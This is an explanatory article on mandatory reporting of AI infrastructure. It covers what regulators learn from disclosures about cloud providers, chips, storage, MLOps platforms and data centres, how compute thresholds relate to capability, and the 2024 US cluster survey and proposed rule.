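# Mandatory reporting of AI infrastructure: what regulators learn from disclosures about cloud providers, chips, storage and data centres

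## What regulators ask about AI infrastructure and why

Mandatory reporting rules for AI infrastructure require firms to give a public authority details of the machines, buildings and software behind their AI. Most of these rules cover the computers a firm owns or rents, the chips inside them, their locations and the companies that control them. Export-control offices, energy ministries, AI regulators and financial supervisors have all written or proposed such rules. As of December 2026, some are in force, others are still proposals, and governments have withdrawn a few.

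Infrastructure matters because AI models take an enormous amount of arithmetic. Developers produce a model by training, in which computers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers using a large body of data. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or sort a document. Both use compute, or computing power, which is measured in operations. An operation, often abbreviated FLOP, is a single arithmetic step. Compute can mean the total number of operations a task took, which is how training is measured, or the number of operations per second, which is how chip speed is measured, and the two are easy to confuse.

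Suppose an insurer has trained a model to read claims, and its supervisor sends it a form with six questions. The insurer answers that it rents its computers from a large American cloud company, uses 256 Nvidia H100 chips, can store three petabytes (three million gigabytes) of data, and manages its models with MLflow, an open-source program. It adds that a property company owns the data centre and that the building is somewhere near Dublin. Existing schemes each cover some of these six items.

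Two real forms come fairly close, though neither is a supervisor's. Companies seeking the Canadian government's help with a large data centre complete the intake form for *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres*, from the federal industry department, ISED. It has fields for the number and specification of the chips, the facility's size in megawatts, the shareholders, the parent company and the address, but no separate field for storage or for model-management software. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a registration form for large models built on campus, covers the number and maker of the training chips; the name, ownership type and location of any outside cloud; and the amount of training data in gigabytes.

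### The six items

A cloud provider is a company that rents computing, storage and networks remotely to customers. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) describes AI as a stack of four layers: applications depend on models, models on cloud data centres, and data centres on specialised chips. An authority asks for the provider's name to find out who else would stop working if that provider did. By Ramzanali's figures, Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two-thirds of the market, and cloud outages have grounded flights and halted government services. If the insurer had named a small Irish provider instead, its supervisor still couldn't conclude that the insurer did not depend on the big three, because the small provider may itself rent from one of them, and so may the company that sells the insurer its fraud-detection software.

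The insurer's 256 chips are accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). They form a cluster if the network connecting them is fast enough for all of them to work on one task. To estimate how large an AI model the firm could train, an authority needs the number of chips and the chip's model, which determines its theoretical top speed. Peking University asks only for the number and the maker, so its question doesn't distinguish a hundred current chips from a hundred that are three generations old. Even a complete answer gives only an upper limit, because real tasks reach only part of the top speed, a share that engineers call utilisation. A large number of chips also doesn't show that the firm is training a large model, since all 256 might be busy with inference, reading claims for customers.

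Storage capacity is the space a firm has for training data, finished models, backups, logs and customer records. Authorities ask about it to learn how much data a firm can hold and whether it has room for the records and copies it would need after a failure. Storage capacity is a poor guide to the size of a model. A trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) take up roughly four terabytes, and a model with a trillion internal numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A hospital with a modest archive of scans can need far more storage than a company training a powerful language model.

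An MLOps (machine-learning operations) platform is software that a firm uses to train, store, deploy, version and monitor its models. Northwest A&F University's *大模型训练平台操作步骤* (2025) is a manual for one such platform. On this platform, the user uploads a dataset, which is labelled V1, and each later version gets the next number. The user then trains a model on that data, usually starting from an existing model, and can deploy it with one click. The platform can test one model alone or several side by side, with scoring done automatically or by human judges.

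Once the supervisor knows which platform the insurer uses, it knows to request the logs, the exact version of the model that rejected a particular claim, and the list of models, from which it can count how many are running. These records may be incomplete, because the firm may run some models outside the platform or may not have switched logging on. In a 2025 Deloitte survey of banks, 24% relied on Excel in managing model risk, and more than a third reported that their tools did not fully support automation or monitoring over a model's life. Use of in-house tools had risen to 40%, from 24% in 2023, and a supervisor can't look up the manual for those. A firm can also keep a record without a platform. Under the British government's *AI Management Essentials tool*, a self-assessment questionnaire, a collection of files can count as a firm's record of its AI systems.

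Identifying who owns a data centre is rarely simple, because one company may own the building, another operate it, a third own the chips and a fourth rent time on them. Under co-location, tenants install their own machines in somebody else's building, so ISED asks applicants whether they will own their GPUs or house tenants who bring theirs. Authorities want the owner's name partly to trace the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, which may be based in a different country from the firm that signed the contract.

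Regulators also have a financial reason to ask about AI infrastructure. In *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* (Internet Policy Review, November 2026), Claudia Koon Ghee Wee points out that when a provider is in financial distress, the survival of an AI service may depend on lenders, investors and operators who are not parties to the service contract. This is a practical concern in England, where around half of the public health service's hospital trusts have access to AI tools that help radiologists review chest X-rays. If an insurer reports that a property company owns the data centre it relies on, the supervisor should not conclude that the company controls the insurer's data, because a landlord typically has keys to the building but no passwords to the machines.

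A data centre's location determines whose inspectors can enter and which power grid supplies it. It does not settle whose law applies to the data, though people often assume it does. A court in the ultimate parent's home country may order the parent to hand over data that a subsidiary holds abroad, and a customer on another continent can use the machines remotely. The insurer may not know the address. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, maps the supply of AI computing by "availability zone", the smallest unit of location that a cloud provider shows to customers through its public interface. A customer can therefore report a zone truthfully without knowing the street address.

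The same mapping exercise helps show how much the form adds. The OECD sends automated queries to the providers' public interfaces to find out which types of GPU they offer in each zone, without asking any users. An authority could do the same, but it would not learn who rents the chips or how many they rent.

### What authorities want the answers for

Some authorities want to predict which firms will be able to build the most capable models, so they care most about firms' chips and whether those chips form one cluster. But hardware only partly determines how fast a firm can develop models. Two firms with identical clusters would file identical hardware forms even if AI did half of the research at one and none at the other. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework under which firms would disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta,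 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

Export-control officers need the exact chip model because US rules grade chips by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, so a chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 16,000. Officers also need the country and the ultimate parent, since a company that cannot import a chip may try to rent it abroad.

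Financial supervisors worry about many firms depending on the same supplier. *RBI fintech risks* (Laransh, 2026) reports that Rohit Jain, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of India, warned in September 2026 that the risk goes beyond the failure of a single institution, because a shared dependence could bring disruption or errors to many institutions at once. No single bank's form can reveal this, so supervisors have to compare forms across banks and count how often each provider appears. For this purpose, consistent provider names are more useful than any chip count.

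In the *Artificial Intelligence in the South African Financial Sector Survey Questions* (2025), from South Africa's Financial Sector Conduct Authority and Prudential Authority, respondents rate "third-party dependencies" and "hardware access and management" as risks on a scale from 1 to 5. The supervisors do not ask for the name of a cloud provider, chip or data centre in any of the 24 questions. They can therefore learn how worried banks are about these risks, but not whether the banks are worried about the same company.

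The Canadian form also covers jurisdiction. ISED asks whether a Canadian-controlled organisation will hold the majority of the project, whether all the data will stay in Canada, and which entities will control the facility or have access to it. The form also helps with planning electricity and water supplies. Applicants describe their total energy needs, their supply agreements and their power usage effectiveness, which is the energy entering the building divided by the energy that reaches the computers. Grid planners need little information about the chips, but they need accurate power figures and the site's location to within a substation, years ahead. Export-control officers may need to know only which country the site is in, rather than its exact location.

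### Why authorities look at hardware

Many authorities ask about AI data, methods or models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for starting with hardware. It argues that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical objects. It also argues that four properties of compute make it useful to a regulator.

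Compute is detectable because large-scale AI often needs thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable, meaning that someone can deny a user access to chips, which is much harder to do with a file already in circulation. It is quantifiable because chips can be counted and their speeds are known. Its supply is also concentrated, as a handful of companies dominate the design of AI chips, their fabrication and the lithography machines used to make them. An authority that doubts a firm's figure may therefore have only a few sellers to ask.

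Of the four properties, quantifiability needs the most care. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". That is fair for chips in a rack, but less obviously true of what those chips did last month, because an authority needs records kept by the firm or its cloud provider to establish that. The properties also apply unevenly to the insurer's six answers. They fit the accelerators and the building that houses them well. But disks are ordinary office purchases and MLOps software is as easy to copy as any other program, so an authority has much less to check the firm's answers against for those two items.

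The limits of the approach that Sastry and colleagues list include better algorithms, which get more from the same chips, and narrow models that need little compute but could still be dangerous. Reporting also creates a risk of leaks, because a government file showing who has which clusters is valuable to competitors and spies. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing altogether. A rule does that by setting a reporting threshold, the size of a cluster, training run or facility above which the duty to report begins.

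### Self-reporting as a method

Everything on the insurer's form is a self-report, meaning unchecked information that a firm is legally required to give about itself. Collecting self-reports costs the authority little and reaches every firm at once, but it is not yet common for AI. The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) describes a survey of 130 central banks and financial authorities, of which only 24% collected data on how their industry was adopting AI and 43% had no plans to start within two years.

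Stockbrokers in India already have to report their use of AI. Members of the National Stock Exchange of India had from 1 to 15 April 2026 to enter their AI systems in the exchange's online portal. Brokers that also belonged to other exchanges filed only there, and the National Stock Exchange passed the answers on. A broker that uses no AI must formally declare this, as IndiaLaw explains, so the authority can distinguish non-use from a failure to reply. Brokers must also keep design approvals, audit logs and vendor contracts ready for inspection. SEBI, the securities regulator, also includes a quarterly AI form in its rulebook for exchanges and similar institutions. The fields that the legal publisher Mondaq lists for the brokers' filing cover what a system does, when the broker first used it and what safeguards it has, but not hardware.

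These filings are reliable only if firms answer honestly, and the incentive to misreport depends on the form's purpose. Firms have reason to overstate their size when applying for Canadian support and to understate it when they are just above a reporting threshold. ISED has a company officer certify that the answers are "complete, true and accurate" and authorise the department to make its own inquiries, so false answers carry some risk for the applicant.

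If definitions are loose, even honest firms can give answers that can't be compared. Suppose the insurer's 256 chips are split evenly between two buildings ten kilometres apart. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if it is geographically dispersed, so the insurer might report one cluster of 256 chips. If a rule counted each building separately, the insurer would have two clusters of 128. With a threshold of 200 chips per cluster, it would have to report only under the first definition.

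Other methods of supervision reveal different facts from reporting and cost more per firm. Inspectors see the machines and records for themselves but can visit only a limited number of sites. Licensing makes a firm wait for permission, while reporting usually lets it carry on. Testing a model measures what it can do, which a list of chips cannot show. But the tester needs access to a finished or nearly finished model, while a hardware report can arrive before training starts. Some schemes combine methods. China's compulsory algorithm filing includes a safety self-assessment by the firm, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the Guangzhou government's guide for local companies.

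An authority can also ask the cloud provider. A know-your-customer rule requires a provider to identify its customers and sometimes to report them. The insurer's cloud company would then give its own figure for the 256 chips, and the supervisor could compare it with the insurer's.

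## What hardware figures say about AI capability

An authority that knows which chips a firm has can calculate how many operations they could perform in a month or a year. Getting from that number to what the firm's models can do takes several more steps, and most of the dispute over hardware reporting concerns those steps. However, the initial calculation is also easy to get wrong.

### From chips to operations

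The formula multiplies four numbers:

operations available = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

At 40% utilisation, a common assumption for large training runs, a cluster with a combined peak of 10^20 operations per second performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations each second. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cluster a tenth as large needs about 290 days. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set reporting thresholds at 10^20 operations per second for clusters and 10^26 operations for training runs.

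The number of chips in a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second depends on which speed one takes from the manufacturer's datasheet. For the SXM version of the H100, which plugs directly into a server's circuit board, NVIDIA (2023) lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and 3,958 trillion at 8-bit. Precision is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number, and using fewer bits makes calculations faster but less exact. NVIDIA explains in a footnote that these speeds assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros, and that they halve without it. Ordinary training rarely uses this shortcut, so the realistic 16-bit peak is about 990 trillion operations per second, and the cluster needs about 101,000 chips.

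| H100 version | Precision | Sparsity | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Chips needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe (plug-in card) | 16-bit | no | 757 | 132,000 |
| SXM | 16-bit | no | 990 | 101,000 |
| SXM | 16-bit | yes | 1,979 | 50,500 |
| SXM | 8-bit | no | 1,979 | 50,500 |
| SXM | 8-bit | yes | 3,958 | 25,300 |

A firm with 60,000 H100 SXM chips is above 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision and well below it at 16-bit. A form that requires a cluster's speed has to specify the precision, and it should also specify whether the figure assumes sparsity. The H100 has the same score at either precision under TPP, the export-control measure.

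Utilisation is the hardest factor for an outsider to check. The run of 10^26 operations takes 39 days at 30% utilisation and 23 days at 50%. Some published examples leave utilisation out. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, an older chip with a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, and acknowledges that this is a simplification. At 40% utilisation the chip would perform about 7.5 × 10^19.

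The insurer's 256 chips, if they are the SXM version, have a combined peak of about 2.5 × 10^17 operations per second. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, they could perform 7.9 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of 10^26. A training run of 10^26 operations would take them 31 years. Chip counts are most useful for ruling things out, and here a supervisor can safely conclude that the insurer is not about to train a model of that size.

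Hardware figures are less useful for catching firms just below a reporting threshold. A threshold for clusters is based on computing speed, and a firm can make up for lower speed by training for longer. A training run that takes 29 days at the threshold would take 32 days on a cluster just below it, with a peak of 9 × 10^19 operations per second. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that longer training runs already account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

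### What storage adds

Regulators can estimate storage needs in a similar way. At four bytes per token, a text corpus of 15 trillion tokens takes up 60 terabytes. The other large item is the model's saved state, which developers store at intervals so that training can resume after a failure. It holds more data than the finished model. In a common setup, each of the model's internal numbers, or parameters, takes up 14 bytes: two for the working copy, four for a more precise copy and eight for two running averages that guide the training. A model with a trillion parameters therefore has a saved state of 14 terabytes.

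The corpus and saved state together come to 74 terabytes, which would fit on four 20-terabyte disks, but the training run could still take a very large amount of computation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with a trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 9 × 10^25 operations, close to the 10^26 threshold. The insurer could store the data for forty such projects in its three petabytes, but it has far too few chips to carry out even one.

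Regulators also cannot tell from storage figures which design a model uses. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only part of the network. If a trillion-parameter model uses 30 billion parameters for each token, training it on the same corpus takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth as many as if it used all its parameters, but requires the same amount of storage.

If a firm reports very large storage, the most likely explanations are video, images, user data and backups. Video fills disks much faster than text. An hour of high-definition footage at five megabits per second takes up 2.25 gigabytes, so 60 terabytes holds about 27,000 hours, or three years from a single camera. Three petabytes would hold a month's footage from about 1,850 cameras, or 300 megabytes of scans and correspondence for each of ten million customers. A developer that never deletes old saved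 states can also need a lot of storage, since 200 of them at 14 terabytes each take up 2.8 petabytes.

### From operations to capability

The case for inferring capability from compute starts with scaling laws. Researchers who trained many models of different sizes found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as training compute rises. A common form of the relationship is:

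loss = E + A × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and A and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If b is 0.1, training with ten times as much compute removes about a fifth of the loss above E.

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, because people can misuse a more capable model in more ways and will rely on it more heavily. They concede that none of the three correlations is perfect and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They use it anyway, for largely practical reasons. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. A developer who cuts compute to stay below a threshold will also generally end up with a weaker model.

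Using more compute also costs more money, so a high threshold exempts small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour. At the same hourly rent, but with 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, the run would cost about $126 million, so these estimates are rough.

Their argument is about the compute a developer uses for a training run. They point out that a threshold for clusters is different because it applies to merely possessing the machines, which could also run finished models. An infrastructure form reports capacity, so the authority must estimate training compute from that before it can use any of the three correlations.

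Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, considers the link between compute and capability too weak to support a rule. Part of the evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. Among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, the best daily scores rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Some small models also beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion.

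These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look because they concern model size, which is only one factor in training compute. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 7.2 × 10^23 operations, more than the 4.2 × 10^23 used by a 176-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens.

Hooker's other objections are harder to answer. A compute threshold treats two models trained with the same compute alike, even if only one has had safety training. Different fields also need very different amounts of compute. The 2023 US order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold without appearing to be more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below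 half of the total. The rules Hooker examined didn't specify how to count operations in a mixture-of-experts model or a product that chains several models together. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that changes with each year's models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because Heim and Koessler want compute used only as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would be examined more closely, including tests of what it can do, and the results would help determine which safeguards the developer needs. The two sides still disagree about whether such a crude filter catches enough of the models that matter. The answer may depend on what a flagged firm has to do, since a false alarm does little harm if it leads to a short form but is expensive if it leads to months of mandatory testing.

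Researchers disagree about whether governments should use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) identifies one group that favours them if they are well designed, another that would avoid them, and a third that would accept them only alongside measures closer to the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that policymakers should not use training compute alone, although it accepts that there are fairly authoritative ways to measure it.

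A fixed threshold also becomes less selective as more models exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. A threshold set to catch a few unusual models could eventually cover many fairly ordinary ones.

### The same capability from fewer operations

Models below the compute threshold come to match the capability of earlier models above it, because developers keep finding better algorithms and training data, which reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency and express it as a multiple. A gain of 3× a year means a developer needs a third as much training compute as a year earlier for the same capability.

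To measure it, they have to compare models released years apart, which is awkward because new models soon score close to 100% on old tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. Their formula is:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The symbol σ stands for an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The resulting estimates of algorithmic efficiency were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. A single number for capability hides some specialisation, and a chip count certainly would too. For example, several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test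 and worse on one that involved images.

Published estimates of the yearly gain range from about 1.1× to 300×, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review from Epoch AI. The review gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2× and 50×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from the same month, collects three lower figures, all about 3× or 4×.

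*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives estimates at the high end. It combines estimates of training compute with scores from a public capability index, then fits a line for each capability level to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach that level falls. The median rate is 16× a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement is 60×.

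The evidence behind all these numbers is thin. Developers often don't publish their training compute, and each line may rest on only a few AI models. Statistical models that cover all developers at once have a different weakness. One assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time. A critic cited by Epoch AI says the true rate could be up to nine times slower than that model suggested.

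The assumed rate of yearly gains matters a great deal for an authority with a fixed threshold. Suppose that reaching some level of capability takes 10^26 operations today. The table shows what the same level would take two years later at different rates, with utilisation at 40%.

| Yearly gain | Operations needed after two years | Time on a cluster of 10^19 operations per second | Time on the insurer's 256 chips |
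|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10^26 | 290 days | 31 years |
| 2× | 2.5 × 10^25 | 72 days | 7.8 years |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 32 days | 3.5 years |
| 10× | 10^24 | 3 days | 114 days |
| 50× | 4 × 10^22 | 3 hours | 5 days |

At 3× a year the supervisor can still ignore the insurer, but at 10× it cannot.

The last column probably exaggerates what a small firm would gain, because some improvements work better at large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, set out to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They began with a small language model, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, all the improvements they tested increased efficiency by a factor of less than 10.

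Gundlach and colleagues trained two designs at a range of sizes: the LSTM, which was standard before 2017, and the Transformer, which underlies nearly all current language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they could account for a 3,360× gain in efficiency. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data, two changes whose benefits grow with scale.

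If this is right, efficiency gains go disproportionately to developers that already have a lot of hardware, and chip counts are more informative about capability than the headline rates imply. But the largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond the tested range. Gundlach and colleagues also left gains from better data out of their total because they considered them too uncertain.

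### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Better data may explain most of the progress, and some of that data comes from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. The student's developer could truthfully report only that 3%. The teacher's training took place earlier, perhaps in another company's data centre and another country, and it is not obvious whose total should include it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises this question about synthetic data, the text that one model writes to train another.

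According to the same article, GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still beat it at many useful tasks, including coding, after OpenAI changed how it spent its compute. Developers first pre-train a model on a large body of text and then refine it in post-training. Since late 2024, post-training has relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, $2 million of the new post-training plus $20 million of pre-training matches $2 million of the older kind plus $200 million of pre-training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises an August 2025 finding that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on at least some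 tests.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. The growth of reinforcement learning has since made this advice outdated. According to one estimate cited by Epoch AI, developers were able to increase reinforcement-learning compute tenfold every four months in 2025. At that pace, it soon becomes a large share of total training compute, which a rule that counts only pre-training would miss.

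OpenAI's hardware was growing while the final training run of its flagship model shrank, so a form about chips would have given regulators a different impression from a form about training runs. The company's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, because finding new techniques took many experiments. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably need more than GPT-4.5.

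### Compute spent on running a model

A model can also do better if it gets more compute each time someone uses it, by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and selecting the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could raise a model trained below a threshold to the level of models above it. Performance may stop improving, however. A model of GPT-4's level might make little use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. Counting inference compute towards the threshold is difficult, because the total would depend on how people use the model as well as on how its developer trained it.

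The EU's AI Act, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code of practice all have training thresholds or comparable benchmarks. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) shows that none of them attaches a duty to inference compute. Infrastructure reports count chips whether they are training a model or running one, so a firm that moves its compute from training to inference still appears in the count.

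Peak speed, the usual measure of a cluster, is a poor guide to how much inference the cluster can do. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from its memory. The SXM version of the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads 3.35 terabytes a second. If it holds a model of 70 billion parameters at one byte each, it can generate at most about 48 tokens a second for a single user. At two operations per parameter per token, this uses about 0.3% of the chip's peak 8-bit speed. Operators can raise total output by serving many users at once, but memory and the links between chips often remain the bottleneck.

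Newer chips have improved in these respects faster than in raw speed. Epoch AI's regularly updated statistics page *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) had grown 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit compute capacity had grown 2.6×. A regulator that tracked only operations per second would have missed more than half of the growth in agentic inference capacity.

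### Training across several sites

Thresholds for clusters are based on the assumption that a large training run needs a large cluster, but OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying that the compute "was not available as part of one cluster".

Ten sites with a peak of 10^19 operations per second each would individually fall well below a threshold of 10^20, but together they would reach it. If they worked as efficiently as a single cluster at 40% utilisation, they would finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. Slower links between sites could lower utilisation, and at 30% the run would take 39 days. Whether the developer has to report the sites depends on whether the rule counts them as one cluster.

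OpenAI's example shows that a rich company can train a model across several large clusters, but not that anyone could train a comparable model on many small clusters around the world linked by ordinary internet connections. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats that as a possible development that would weaken limits on unmonitored clusters, and it considers several responses. Governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters. They could also lower the size at which monitoring starts, though this would make tracking more intrusive. Internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but competent adversaries might disguise them.

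### Capacity and use

Even an exact chip count gives only an upper limit on how much computing a firm could have done. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, used estimates of the 16-bit speed of Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta to calculate that it could carry out 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. In the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took, the data centre could do about 70. A regulator that knew only what hardware was there could not tell whether the site had spent that time on 70 such runs, one run 70 times as large, or answering customers' questions.

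OpenAI trained a smaller model for GPT-5 than its computing capacity would, on paper, have allowed. If GPT-5 had continued the pattern of earlier GPT models, it would have needed 10^27 operations of pre-training, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to computing power equivalent to 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024. At 40% utilisation, all of that computing power together would have completed such a run in about 76 days.

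Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to inference or training released models, according to media reports summarised in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Epoch AI says the company split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development in 2025.

The firm that owns AI chips may not be the one that uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so a form that covered only a firm's own chips would greatly understate how much compute two of the leading developers use. It would also overstate how much Google uses to develop AI. Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business. Some of the rest ran systems such as those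 that recommend content to users. Meta also uses many of its chips for recommendations. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total.

The company using a set of chips can change even when the owner doesn't. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, with computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, to its competitor Anthropic. xAI's reports as owner would list the same machines before and after the deal. In other cases it is unclear which company the compute should be counted under. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, OpenAI shares the revenue but doesn't control the chips. Counting those chips as OpenAI's would add about 25% to its total compute.

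Firms at the other extreme use powerful AI but have no chips to report. Suppose the insurer gives up its 256 H100s and sends its claims over the internet to one of the leading models. It would then report zero chips, despite using a far more capable model than before. If it processes 100,000 claims a day at 10,000 tokens each, the daily total is a billion tokens. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would need 2 × 10^20 operations a day to process them, which six H100s could do at 40% utilisation and about two dozen at 10%. The provider owns those chips and shares them among many customers.

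Some users may not need a provider. Epoch AI estimates that capabilities found only in the most advanced models are likely to become widely available within a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. If a firm runs one of these models, a supervisor would learn more about what its AI can do from the model's name than from any question about hardware.

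## The 2024 US survey and proposed rule on large computing clusters

For about a year, the US government required some companies to report their largest clusters. President Biden ordered the reporting in October 2023, and the Department of Commerce began it with a compulsory survey in January 2024. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly notices. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

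### The order and the survey

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to impose reporting duties on AI developers and on holders of large computing clusters.

Developers had to report on "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are, or could easily be modified to be, very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Developers had to report their training plans, who owned and held the model's weights (its internal numbers), how they protected the training process and the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities.

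The other duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster, whether or not they built models, to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order did not require firms to report the number and model of the chips, without which officials couldn't check the total. It also did not mention storage or model-management software.

Commerce issued its survey on 26 January 2024. The same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke at the Hoover Institution about using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make technology companies report on their AI models, according to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). Three days later, the White House confirmed in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) that developers of the most powerful systems also had to report computing clusters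 able to train them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that also runs export controls, sent the survey to companies identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. A company that owned a huge cluster but developed no such models may therefore not have received it, even though the order covered that company too.

### The thresholds in the proposed rule

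BIS published its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September and accepted comments for a month. The rule would have required firms to identify themselves once they crossed a threshold, so BIS would no longer have depended on its own list of companies. The bureau's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), names cloud providers alongside developers and describes the January survey as a pilot.

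The order had set interim thresholds and required Commerce to update them regularly. BIS kept the main numbers but changed several of the conditions attached to them.

| | Order's interim thresholds | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | more than 10^26 operations | more than 10^26 operations |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | more than 10^23 operations | left to a separate survey |
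| Peak speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | more than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
| Network speed within a cluster | over 100 gigabits per second | over 300 gigabits per second |
| Place | all machines in one data centre | no such condition |

The law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) notes that the proposed rule's higher network speed raised the threshold for clusters. A cluster linked at 200 gigabits per second met the order's definition but not the rule's. The rule also widened the definition by dropping the single-data-centre condition, so machines in two neighbouring buildings could count as one cluster.

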